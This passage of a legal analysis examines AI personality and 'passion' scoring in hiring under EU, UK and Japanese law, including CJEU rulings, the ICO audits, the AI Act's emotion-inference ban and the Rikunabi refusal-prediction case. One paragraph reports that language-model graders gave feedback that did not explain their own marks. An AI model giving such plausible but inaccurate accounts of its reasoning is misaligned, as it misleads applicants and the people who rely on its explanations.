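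The passion score by itself is a harder case, because it makes up only half of the fit score. An applicant with a 1 for passion fails even with top marks for the other two traits (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.0). With a 2, she can barely pass if both other scores are 5. The passion score is decisive for some applicants but not for others, and the CJEU did not have to consider such a score. If the hotel gave passion a weight of only 5%, raising it from 1 to 5 would add just 0.2 to the fit score, and a vendor that supplied only the passion score could reasonably argue that it did not determine the outcome.

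Human review could also take the case outside the ruling, but a manager who just clicks "reject" is not enough. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in the decision, because the staff still followed the score almost every time. The court set no percentage for how often staff must follow a score before it counts as decisive. If managers interview 3 of every 1,000 low scorers, the score is plainly decisive, and if they interview 300, it probably isn't. Between those rates, it is hard to tell whether managers are following the score or would have reached the same view on their own. The hotel could check by asking them to assess a random sample of recordings without seeing the scores.

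A hiring vendor can also argue, as SCHUFA could not, that it is only a processor. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. SCHUFA was a controller with its own files on people. A vendor that scores only the hotel's applicants, on the hotel's instructions, may be a processor, in which case the hotel makes the automated decision and is responsible for it. The court's worry about a gap is also weaker here, because the hotel can require the vendor to supply the information needed for an explanation. A vendor that adds material from the web, as Eightfold's opponents allege it does, is much more like SCHUFA.

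### Explaining the score

CK, an Austrian woman, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year so that she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result, but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it. The company had to explain intelligibly which of her data it had used and how.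 The CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

The hotel could easily give Dana part of such an explanation by telling her that with a 3 for passion, she would have scored 3.75 and passed. But that wouldn't explain why she got a 2. To investigate, the vendor could change one thing at a time in her transcript and score it again. If replacing "I think I'd enjoy it" with "I'd love it" raises the 2 to a 3, Dana could say that she was being modest, and a lawyer could ask why the software gives a higher score for a manner of speaking.

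A language model's own written reasons are a riskier basis for an explanation. The CJEU requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". In the experiment on hedged answers, the models' feedback often failed to explain the difference in marks. A vendor that forwards such feedback may give applicants a plausible but wrong account of their scores.

A vendor or employer cannot refuse to explain a score because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A vendor may still be able to keep its source code private. Kronos obtained similar protection in the United States, where the EEOC, but not Vicky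 Sandy, was entitled to the validity studies.

These duties apply to solely automated decisions. If managers genuinely review every application, Dana can still ask for her data, but her claim under the GDPR to an explanation of the software's logic is weaker.

### Access to an opinion, and correcting it

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked for his marked script after failing an exam. The examining body refused, saying the script was not personal data. The CJEU disagreed in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). It held that personal data can include opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person, so both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The court was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition has hardly changed.

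A passion score fits this reasoning well because it records an evaluation of Dana and affects her chance of a job, so she can ask for a copy. Getting one is simpler than under US consumer-reporting law, where a vendor might try to withhold the score as a "risk predictor". However, Nowak's right of access did not extend to the exam questions, so Dana might not get the vendor's general rubric this way.

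Correcting the score is much harder. Nowak could not use data-protection law to replace his wrong answers with right ones, because an exam tests what the candidate knew that day, and wrong answers are evidence of that. The CJEU said a candidate could have errors corrected such as mixed-up scripts, missing pages, or comments that misstate the examiner's view. Dana could likewise demand a correction if the vendor scored another applicant's recording or somebody entered the software's 3 as a 2.

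A vendor could answer, as Predictim could have under US law, that the 2 accurately records its software's evaluation. Dana's best reply is that the court judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. The score is meant to show the hotel how passionate she is, so it is inaccurate if it does not measure passion. The GDPR strengthens this argument by requiring a controller to be able to demonstrate that its data is accurate. But a court that follows *Nowak* closely might still treat the score like an examiner's opinion, which a candidate may read and dispute but not rewrite.

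The ruling also suggests that candidates can have their answers and assessments erased once nobody can challenge the exam result. An employer should keep the scores until the deadline for legal claims has passed, but it would struggle to justify keeping them indefinitely to train the vendor's next model.

### Health, belief and ethnicity

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information revealing someone's health, religious beliefs or ethnic origin. An employer or vendor needs a specific legal ground to use it, and the grounds for using it in an automated decision are narrower.

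Candidates can reveal special category data in an interview without being asked for it. Dana might illustrate her enthusiasm by talking about a youth group she runs at her church, or explain a gap in her CV by mentioning treatment for depression. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that data can fall into a special category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly, as when a partner's name implies someone's sexual orientation. On a strict reading of that ruling, many interview transcripts would contain special category data. A vendor can reduce the risk by removing such passages before scoring, but it still has to process them to remove them.

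Whether the score is special category data is less clear. A report that labels someone "possibly depressed" contains health data. A low mark for positivity, one of the traits in Aon's ADEPT-15, might reflect depression, but it might equally reflect a reserved temperament or a bad morning. An applicant would probably need evidence that the vendor intended to infer a health condition or that the score identified one fairly reliably.

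Attempts to check for bias have caused more immediate problems. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several vendors guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, without telling the applicants. The ICO treats guesses about ethnicity as special category data, and considers guesses about either trait too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

A calculation shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a vendor scores equal numbers of people from two groups, and 60% of one and 45% of the other pass. The ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold that many of the audited vendors used. Now suppose the vendor guesses each person's group and is right 87% of the time, the accuracy reported for the software that guessed race in HireVue's training data. If its errors are random, the rates it sees are:

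0.87 × 60% + 0.13 × 45% ≈ 58%

0.87 × 45% + 0.13 × 60% ≈ 47%

The ratio rises to 0.81 and the vendor passes its own test, although the selection has not changed. The ICO suggests asking candidates directly which group they belong to, in an optional survey after the recruitment process. Those who answer may not be typical, but the vendor will know their group.

### Why an applicant's consent is weak

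EU law allows a solely automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where the ground is a contract or consent, the applicant can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, but the employer decides who gets the job. If refusing the software means losing the interview, an applicant's agreement shows little about whether she minds being scored. The UK Information Commissioner's Office found in 2026 that many UK employers relied on consent or on a contract as their legal basis, and said neither was likely to be appropriate in most recruitment. Consent would be more convincing if the employer offered a human interview on equal terms, but some applicants would then choose it, and the software would save less time.

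Employers have a better argument under the contract exception. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automated means to remove irrelevant ones and draw up a shortlist. That helps a company with 10,000 applicants for 100 places more than a hotel with 60 applicants for a single job. It also supports some form of automated sifting, but doesn't show that the employer needed to rate anyone's passion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making this exception easier to use.

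### What the ICO found in vendors' tools

The ICO audited vendors of recruitment software between August 2023 and May 2024. The vendors took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not name them. They accepted 97% of its 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The audits covered tools that predict personality from language, tone and content in video interviews, but not emotion detection or generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the language-model graders that have since become common.

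One vendor had built a database from job-networking sites and data brokers, guessed people's gender and ethnicity, and let recruiters filter candidates by those guesses. Its policy was to delete profiles after a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another vendor, which scored written answers to interview questions, referred applicants to the employer's privacy policy, which referred them back to the vendor's.

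In the finding most relevant to trait scores, the ICO reported that a vendor had not formally tested its software's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because the software gave only indicative grades in a few areas, and recruiters were trained and could correct them. It said the same standard would usually not be enough if the software made decisions without human intervention. The ICO's position comes closer to requiring validity than New York's bias audit, which a random score can pass. A British employer that automatically rejected applicants based on a score that had not been formally tested would have difficulty defending the process as fair.

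Several vendors had also wrongly described themselves as processors, and some tried to make the employer responsible for all compliance. A vendor that trains one central model on every customer's applicants is a controller for that training, regardless of its contract, but it can still be a processor when it runs the finished model on the hotel's instructions. Under the ICO's distinction, vendors can still raise the processor defence to the reasoning in SCHUFA, but they also have a reason to build a separate model for each employer. One audited company did this, and trained and tested each model only on that employer's candidates.

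### The United Kingdom's looser rules

The CJEU decided *OQ v Land Hessen* after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it. The case interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK's version of that article with four new ones. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a permissive system with safeguards, and notes that it does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

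If Dana's hotel were in Manchester, it could now rely on its "legitimate interests" to reject her automatically, instead of needing her consent or another exception. It would have to have a genuine purpose and need the data for that purpose, and Dana's interests must not outweigh its own. Saving recruiters' time is a genuine purpose, but if nobody has shown that the passion score helps to identify good receptionists, the hotel would struggle to explain why it needed the score. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special category data, so a score that draws on someone's health would still require explicit consent or a narrow legal ground.

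Under the act, anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A light human check is therefore unlikely to be enough when a personality score carries heavy weight. Ministers can make regulations that change what counts as meaningful involvement. The safeguards cover decisions taken "by or on behalf of" a controller, so the hotel cannot avoid them by having the vendor send the rejection emails.

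According to Inside Privacy's *ADM in recruitment*, the draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026 was its first detailed interpretation of the new rules. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May. In its accompanying findings on recruitment, the ICO looks for meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate at every stage. Managers who only glance at the low scorers before rejecting them do not meet that standard.

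The ICO does not treat every automatic rejection as a decision about the applicant. If software asks whether applicants have the right to work in the UK and removes those who answer no, the ICO considers that it has only applied a fixed rule. Judge Lin made a similar distinction in *Mobley v. Workday*, using a spreadsheet as her example. Scoring an applicant for passion goes beyond applying a fixed rule, because the software has to evaluate the applicant.

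The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 70% of employers expected to use more automation and AI in recruitment within five years. Britain's looser law will make that easier there than in the EU. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* points out that the EU has not relaxed its restrictions, although some member states authorise automated decisions in particular circumstances. An employer that recruits in both places may find it simplest to have people review every rejection.

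### Is "passion" in a voice an emotion?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules about the software itself. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from that month, which do not bind courts, apply the ban to job interviews because they count applicants as part of the workplace.

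The Commission reads the ban as limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing. The act's preamble gives happiness, anger, excitement, contempt and satisfaction as examples of emotions, and it distinguishes inferring them from detecting an obvious expression. Software may record that a candidate is smiling or speaking loudly, but it may not conclude from this that she is happy. Inferring joy or contempt from interview recordings, as HireVue's former partner allegedly did, would clearly violate the ban today.

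Passion is harder to classify because the word can mean a passing feeling or a lasting commitment. If the software infers from a quick, lively voice that Dana felt excited about the job, it has inferred an emotion, even if the vendor calls the result "motivation". If it predicts from the same recording how long she will stay at the hotel, the vendor can argue that it has inferred no emotion. A regulator would want to know how the model reached its prediction and what its training labels recorded. Labels from people who rated clips for "enthusiasm" probably record an emotion, unlike staff records of how long people stayed.

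| What the software does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers enthusiasm from pitch and pace and reports it as passion | Banned |
| Predicts length of employment from voice, with no emotion label | Arguable |
| Infers conscientiousness from a face | Probably not banned, but high-risk |
| Judges passion from the words in a transcript | Not banned, but high-risk |
| Records only that an applicant spoke loudly | Not banned for that reason alone |

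The fourth row means that a vendor can lawfully give Dana the same 2 for passion as long as it reads her words and ignores her voice. The Commission's guidelines say that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban because the text is not biometric data. But if the transcript also marks pauses, laughter or speaking speed, and the model uses them to judge enthusiasm, it is again working from her voice.

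There is a reasonable case for the distinction, though scores based on text have similar problems. According to the act's preamble, the scientific basis of emotion recognition is doubtful because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. Applicants also control their words better than their faces. But words vary with culture too, and the experiments on Indian transcripts and hedged answers found score gaps from text alone. A transcript of a short answer is no better evidence of passion than a recording of it. The ban stops vendors from using one doubtful source of evidence but does not require them to find a good one.

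The ban has another gap because it covers only emotions. Retorio's software, which a German broadcaster tested with glasses and a headscarf, rated personality traits from video. Inferring a trait such as conscientiousness from a face probably remains lawful, although the evidence for it is no stronger than for inferring emotions.

### Duties for high-risk hiring software

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors can claim an exemption for tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not for tools that profile people, so vendors of trait scores cannot claim it. The act also applies to vendors outside the EU if employers use their scores in the EU.

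Most of the duties fall on the vendor. It must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records, design the software so that people can oversee it, and give employers instructions that state how accurate it is. It must also examine its training data for bias and set out its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. For a passion score, the vendor must state what the labels represent. If they came from strangers watching clips, it would have to explain why those impressions are a valid measure of passion. In hiring, however, the vendor normally assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the explanation before the product goes on sale.

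The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with authority to oversee the software, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in a decision that significantly affects her. This right is broader than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because it also covers decisions made partly by people. A private hotel would not normally have to carry out the act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

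An employer that puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it can take on the vendor's duties. Changing Dana's weights within the options the vendor provides probably would not count as a substantial modification. Rejecting applicants with a tool that the vendor sold for staff training might, since that changes the tool's intended purpose.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software. Systems already on the market by the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors an incentive to launch early and then argue that each update is minor. Until the duties apply, Dana would have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, which already apply, and on the ban on inferring emotions.

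### Fines and enforcement

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act: banned emotion inference | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR: automated decisions and applicants' rights | €20 million or 4% |
| UK GDPR: the same | £17.5 million or 4% |

The AI Act caps fines at the higher figure for most companies and at the lower figure for small and medium-sized businesses. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €700,000 for selling banned emotion software, while a hotel group with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million for using it.

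Applicants can also claim compensation under the GDPR, but the CJEU has held that they must show actual damage, which can include distress. The GDPR sets no fixed sum per person like the $1,000 available under Illinois's biometric-privacy law, so claims by a group of rejected applicants are a smaller financial risk for a European employer than for an American one.

No European regulator is publicly known to have fined a vendor or employer over a trait score used in hiring. The closest case may be from Hungary, where the data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) in 2022 for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer-service calls. That case involved customers and existing staff, not job applicants. In Britain, the 16 employers that the ICO judged likely to be making automated decisions agreed to act on its recommendations, and the ICO has asked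 for evidence that they have.

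## Rikunabi: predictions of job applicants' commitment in Japan

In March 2018, Recruit Career, which ran the Japanese student job site Rikunabi, began selling employers predictions of which applicants would turn down a job offer. The company based the predictions on students' activity on the site. Two regulators intervened in 2019, and legislators later changed Japan's data-protection and employment law in response.

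According to Recruit Career's *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding “Rikunabi DMP Follow”* (2019), the service had scored 74,878 students before it closed that August. Thirty-eight companies had signed contracts, and 34 of them had received scores. They paid a fee, which Recruit Career's account does not specify. *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting* (Kudo, Arai and Ema, 2020) lists Honda, Toyota and Mitsubishi Electric among the customers.

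### From browsing history to a named student

Japanese students in the same year group all look for graduate jobs at the same time, so a strong candidate may hold several offers. If she turns down an employer, it struggles to replace her because most other candidates already have offers too. Employers also have to make extra offers to allow for refusals. To hire 100 graduates, an employer needs to make about 105 offers if each student has a 5% chance of refusing, but 200 if the chance is 50%.

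Recruit Career built a separate model for each employer. It compared the Rikunabi activity of the previous year's applicants who withdrew or declined an offer with the activity of those who accepted. It then gave each current applicant a score from 0 to 1 and usually converted the score into stars. In its sample report, scores of 0.23 and 0.4 both became two stars. The company said that a score of 0.4 did not mean a 40% chance of refusing, so an employer could use the scores to compare applicants but not to work out how many offers to make.

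The method of matching browsing records to people later became a legal problem. Suppose Dana is a student in Tokyo who has applied to a hotel chain for a graduate job, and the hotel knows her as applicant 10002. Until February 2019, the service worked like this:

1. The hotel sent Recruit Career her applicant number and information from a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. It did not send her name.
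2. Recruit Career used the cookie to find the same browser's activity on Rikunabi and calculated a score of, say, 0.53.
3. It sent the score back under number 10002, and the hotel looked up whose number that was.

Recruit Career could therefore say that it did not know whose browser it had analysed, although its customer did. In March 2019, Recruit Career switched to a simpler method, in which employers sent applicants' names and it matched them to Rikunabi accounts.

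### What the data-protection regulator found

Under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company generally needs a person's consent before giving their personal data to another company. Recruit Career rewrote its privacy policy when it began using names, but some of the site's screens kept the old text. In August 2019, the company reported that it had passed on the data of 7,983 students without their consent, about 11% of those it had scored.

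The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national data-protection regulator, issued an admonishment on 26 August, its first since its creation in 2016. The commission found that Recruit Career had designed the service without considering how the law applied to exchanging data with employers, and had no system that could catch the mistake in the privacy policy. Recruit Career explained that the service was a trial product and had bypassed some of the usual checks.

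The commission also told the company to explain its data sharing more clearly. Even in the new policy, Recruit Career said only that it might analyse students' activity and give employers information that "supports recruiting activities". In *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い*, a lawyer's article on applicants' personal information, Shiraishi (白石, 2026) argues that no student could have realised from this wording that an employer would receive a prediction of whether she would refuse its offer. The students who had agreed to the policy were therefore not much better informed than the 7,983 who had not.

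A company doesn't need consent to send data to a contractor that processes it on the company's behalf, and Recruit Career's agreements with employers were outsourcing contracts. But Recruit Career added its own records of what students had done on Rikunabi, which made it more like SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, than a contractor that only processes its customer's files.

Consent was central partly because Japanese employers have wide freedom to choose whom they hire. In the 1973 Mitsubishi Plastics case, the Supreme Court held that an employer could investigate applicants' beliefs and reject them on that basis. Shiraishi notes that later legislation has narrowed the freedom to investigate. Still, a regulator would have had trouble arguing that an employer may not prefer students who are likely to accept an offer. It was much easier to establish that Recruit Career had passed on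 students' data without permission.

On 4 December the commission issued a second admonishment, to Recruit Career and its parent company, Recruit, partly over the earlier cookie method. Takechi (竹地, 2023), in *リクナビ事件のその後*, a study of the legal response to the case, reports that the commission called this method an extremely improper way of avoiding the consent requirement. Recruit Career had known employers could identify the students, but had not asked for consent because it could not identify them itself.

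Employers could not leave compliance to the vendor. The commission told the client companies to notify applicants properly of their purposes for using personal data, or to publish those purposes. Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) says that the commission also criticised the legal checks that Recruit, one of these clients, made before sending applicants' data to outside companies.

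Recruit Career had to reform its procedures and report back by 30 September, but the commission did not fine anyone. Its parent group expected no significant effect on annual results. The damage to Recruit Career's reputation was probably greater. In a newspaper survey that Kudo and colleagues cite, about 40% of students said they would use Rikunabi less, and some universities stopped recommending it.

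### What the labour authorities added

The Employment Security Act regulates job placement and recruitment, and its guidelines require companies to collect applicants' information by lawful and fair means. On 6 September 2019, the Tokyo Labour Bureau found that the service had violated both the act and the guidelines. According to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019), the bureau told Recruit Career, among other things, to check all its job-advertising and placement businesses for violations and to answer students' questions about their data. Recruit Career also had to run its businesses in line with their primary purpose. Kudo and colleagues take this to mean that an intermediary should serve students as well as the employers that pay it.

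The labour ministry went further that September and December, in notices to industry groups that told recruitment companies not to run such services and employers not to use them. Shiraishi quotes the ministry's reasoning that if an employer secretly learns about a student's interest in other companies before deciding whether to hire her, her position becomes weaker and she may be afraid to look for jobs freely. The ministry said that consent would not necessarily solve this problem, and that students who wanted a job with a particular employer could hardly refuse.

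The ministry's reasoning is more useful to applicants than the commission's findings about the privacy policy, because the ministry objected to the service itself. Under data-protection law, Recruit Career could perhaps have continued the service with a clearer policy and a working consent form.

The Employment Security Act also protects applicants' secrets, meaning facts that are not generally known and that a person has a reasonable interest in keeping private. Kudo and colleagues think a student's chance of refusing might qualify, because she would be unlikely to tell an employer that she was hesitating. They also raise the opposite view, that the score was only the vendor's evaluation and not personal information. Shiraishi treats the score as personal information, which seems the better view because the score was about an identifiable student and employers bought it to help them deal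 with her. The CJEU reasoned similarly about an examiner's comments in *Nowak*.

### Did the scores cost anyone a job?

Recruit Career required customers to promise not to use the scores for selection, and said its sales staff checked how customers were using them. Thirteen companies, including Aflac, YKK and Kyocera, said they had used the scores to follow up with applicants and candidates. Mitsubishi Electric said it had analysed the behaviour of people who declined offers, and Daiwa Institute of Research said it had been testing the technology.

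These explanations may be true. A company that has already made an offer might phone a hesitant student to answer her questions, which could help her. But the service also predicted whether applicants would withdraw before they had an offer, when the employer could still reject them. A personnel manager told the Japanese business press that when two students had equal evaluations, it was efficient to concentrate on the one whose chance of declining was 5% rather than 50%.

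A recruiter who does this can truthfully say that they never rejected anyone because of a score. But if Dana gets three stars and another student gets one, the hotel might phone the other student first and fill the job before calling Dana. The remark shows why an employer would be tempted to use the scores this way, but it does not prove that any of Recruit Career's customers did.

The regulators did not need to resolve this. Transferring personal data without consent breaks the law whatever the recipient does with it, and the labour ministry was concerned about students' weaker position as well as any eventual rejection. By contrast, Erin Kistler, who is suing Eightfold in the United States, may have to show concrete harm before a federal court will hear her claim. A Japanese student who wanted compensation for a lost job would still need evidence that the score had contributed to the decision.

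### Data that becomes personal in the recipient's hands

On 13 December 2019, nine days after its second admonishment, the commission published its plan for reforming the data-protection act (Fujino [藤野], 2019, *2020 年個人情報保護法改正の内容が明確化*). Parliament passed the amendments in June 2020, and a commission official told legislators that one of them drew on the lessons of Rikunabi. The amendments took effect on 1 April 2022, according to the commission's leaflet *令和２年改正個人情報保護法の主なポイントをご紹介します* (2022).

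That amendment, now Article 31, applies to information that does not identify anyone to the sender but that the sender expects to become personal data once the recipient has it. The sender must confirm that the person has consented before sharing it. In Dana's case, Recruit Career holds a score for applicant 10002 and expects the hotel to connect it to her name. Recruit Career would now have to confirm that she had agreed to this, even if it could not find out who she was.

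The rule closes the loophole that the cookie method relied on, but it does not require the score to be accurate. It also does not apply if the hotel analyses its own applicants' data without sharing it.

Other amendments in the same package could help with trait scores more generally. Companies may not use personal information in ways that are likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts. People can ask to see records of when their data was transferred to other companies, and can demand that a company stop using their data if that use is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. Takechi thinks this last right would cover an applicant who got an unfairly low score from a badly designed model because of her group, even if nobody intended it. It is less clear whether the ban on improper use covers unintended bias. Japan's data-protection law may therefore offer little equivalent to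 an American disparate-impact claim.

The maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order from the commission rose from ¥300,000 to ¥100 million. Recruit Career received admonishments, which are a step below such an order.

### Is a predicted refusal a measure of commitment?

An employer could easily read a low chance of refusal as a sign of commitment or enthusiasm, since someone who badly wants to work for a hotel is presumably less likely to turn it down. Whether a score predicts refusal or enthusiasm, recruiters will be tempted to favour applicants who seem keen.

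The prediction is easier to check than a passion score because the employer eventually finds out who declined. Recruit Career could have compared its scores with the following year's refusals without defining commitment. The company included no such results in its August account and did not publish its formulas.

But refusals also depend on a student's alternatives. Suppose every student is equally enthusiastic about all the companies that make her an offer and picks one at random. A student with *n* offers then turns down any particular employer with a probability of:

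1 − 1/*n*

Suppose a student will accept one job and is equally likely to choose any of her offers. She will never refuse an employer if she has only one offer, but with four offers she has a 75% chance of refusing each employer, even if she is just as enthusiastic. Better candidates tend to get more offers, so an employer that avoids applicants who are likely to refuse may miss some of the best ones. A committed student could also decline because of family circumstances or a higher salary elsewhere.

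The two kinds of score also use different information. The labour ministry objected to employers learning from a third party about students' dealings with other companies. A passion score based only on Dana's recorded answers to the hotel's questions would reveal much less about her other applications. Shiraishi thinks an employer may generally analyse information that applicants have given it directly, even to predict refusals, but could have difficulty under employment law if an outside company adds data from elsewhere. A vendor that looked up Dana's browsing history to judge her passion would be in a similar position to Recruit Career.

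A trait score can create a different problem if it reveals an applicant's beliefs. The guidelines under the Employment Security Act generally forbid employers to collect information about applicants' thoughts and creeds, which the labour ministry says include their outlook on life and principles for living. A score for "integrity" might reflect such principles, particularly if the interview asked what the applicant believed in. The prevailing view in data-protection law is that inferring a sensitive fact does not count as acquiring it. Shiraishi says it is unclear whether an inference counts as collection under employment law, and cites another lawyer who argues that employers should not use AI to infer beliefs at all. Vendors would be safer scoring how an applicant handled a past complaint than scoring the applicant's values.

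### Later rules on AI in hiring

Legislators amended the Employment Security Act in 2022, and most of the changes took effect that October. Job sites that collect information about applicants must now disclose why they collect, keep and use it. According to the labour ministry (厚生労働省), these include sites whose information cannot identify anyone, so a vendor could not avoid regulation by replacing names with cookies. When a company needs an applicant's consent, it must be given freely and clearly, and the company may not require her to accept unnecessary uses of her data as a condition of its service.

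Job sites must also try to publish the main factors they use to rank applicants, but they don't have to publish the formula. If a site ranked Dana by predicted commitment, it might have to disclose that factor but not explain why she ranked where she did. Takechi objects that companies still have no general duty to explain how they profile people, which makes it extremely difficult for an applicant to tell whether her score is accurate or fair. The labour ministry's advisory council had left specific rules on AI and matching algorithms for later discussion.

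In January 2026, Shiraishi still applied these two general statutes to AI interviews and pass-or-fail scores, and cited the EU's AI Act as an example of rules written specifically for AI. Japan's data-protection guidelines require companies to describe profiling specifically enough for people to anticipate it. A Tokyo hotel that scored Dana's answers should therefore tell her that it analyses them and uses the results to decide whom to hire. If the hotel sent her answers to an outside generative-AI service that also trained its models on them, Shiraishi believes the hotel would need her consent, because it could no longer treat the arrangement as outsourcing.
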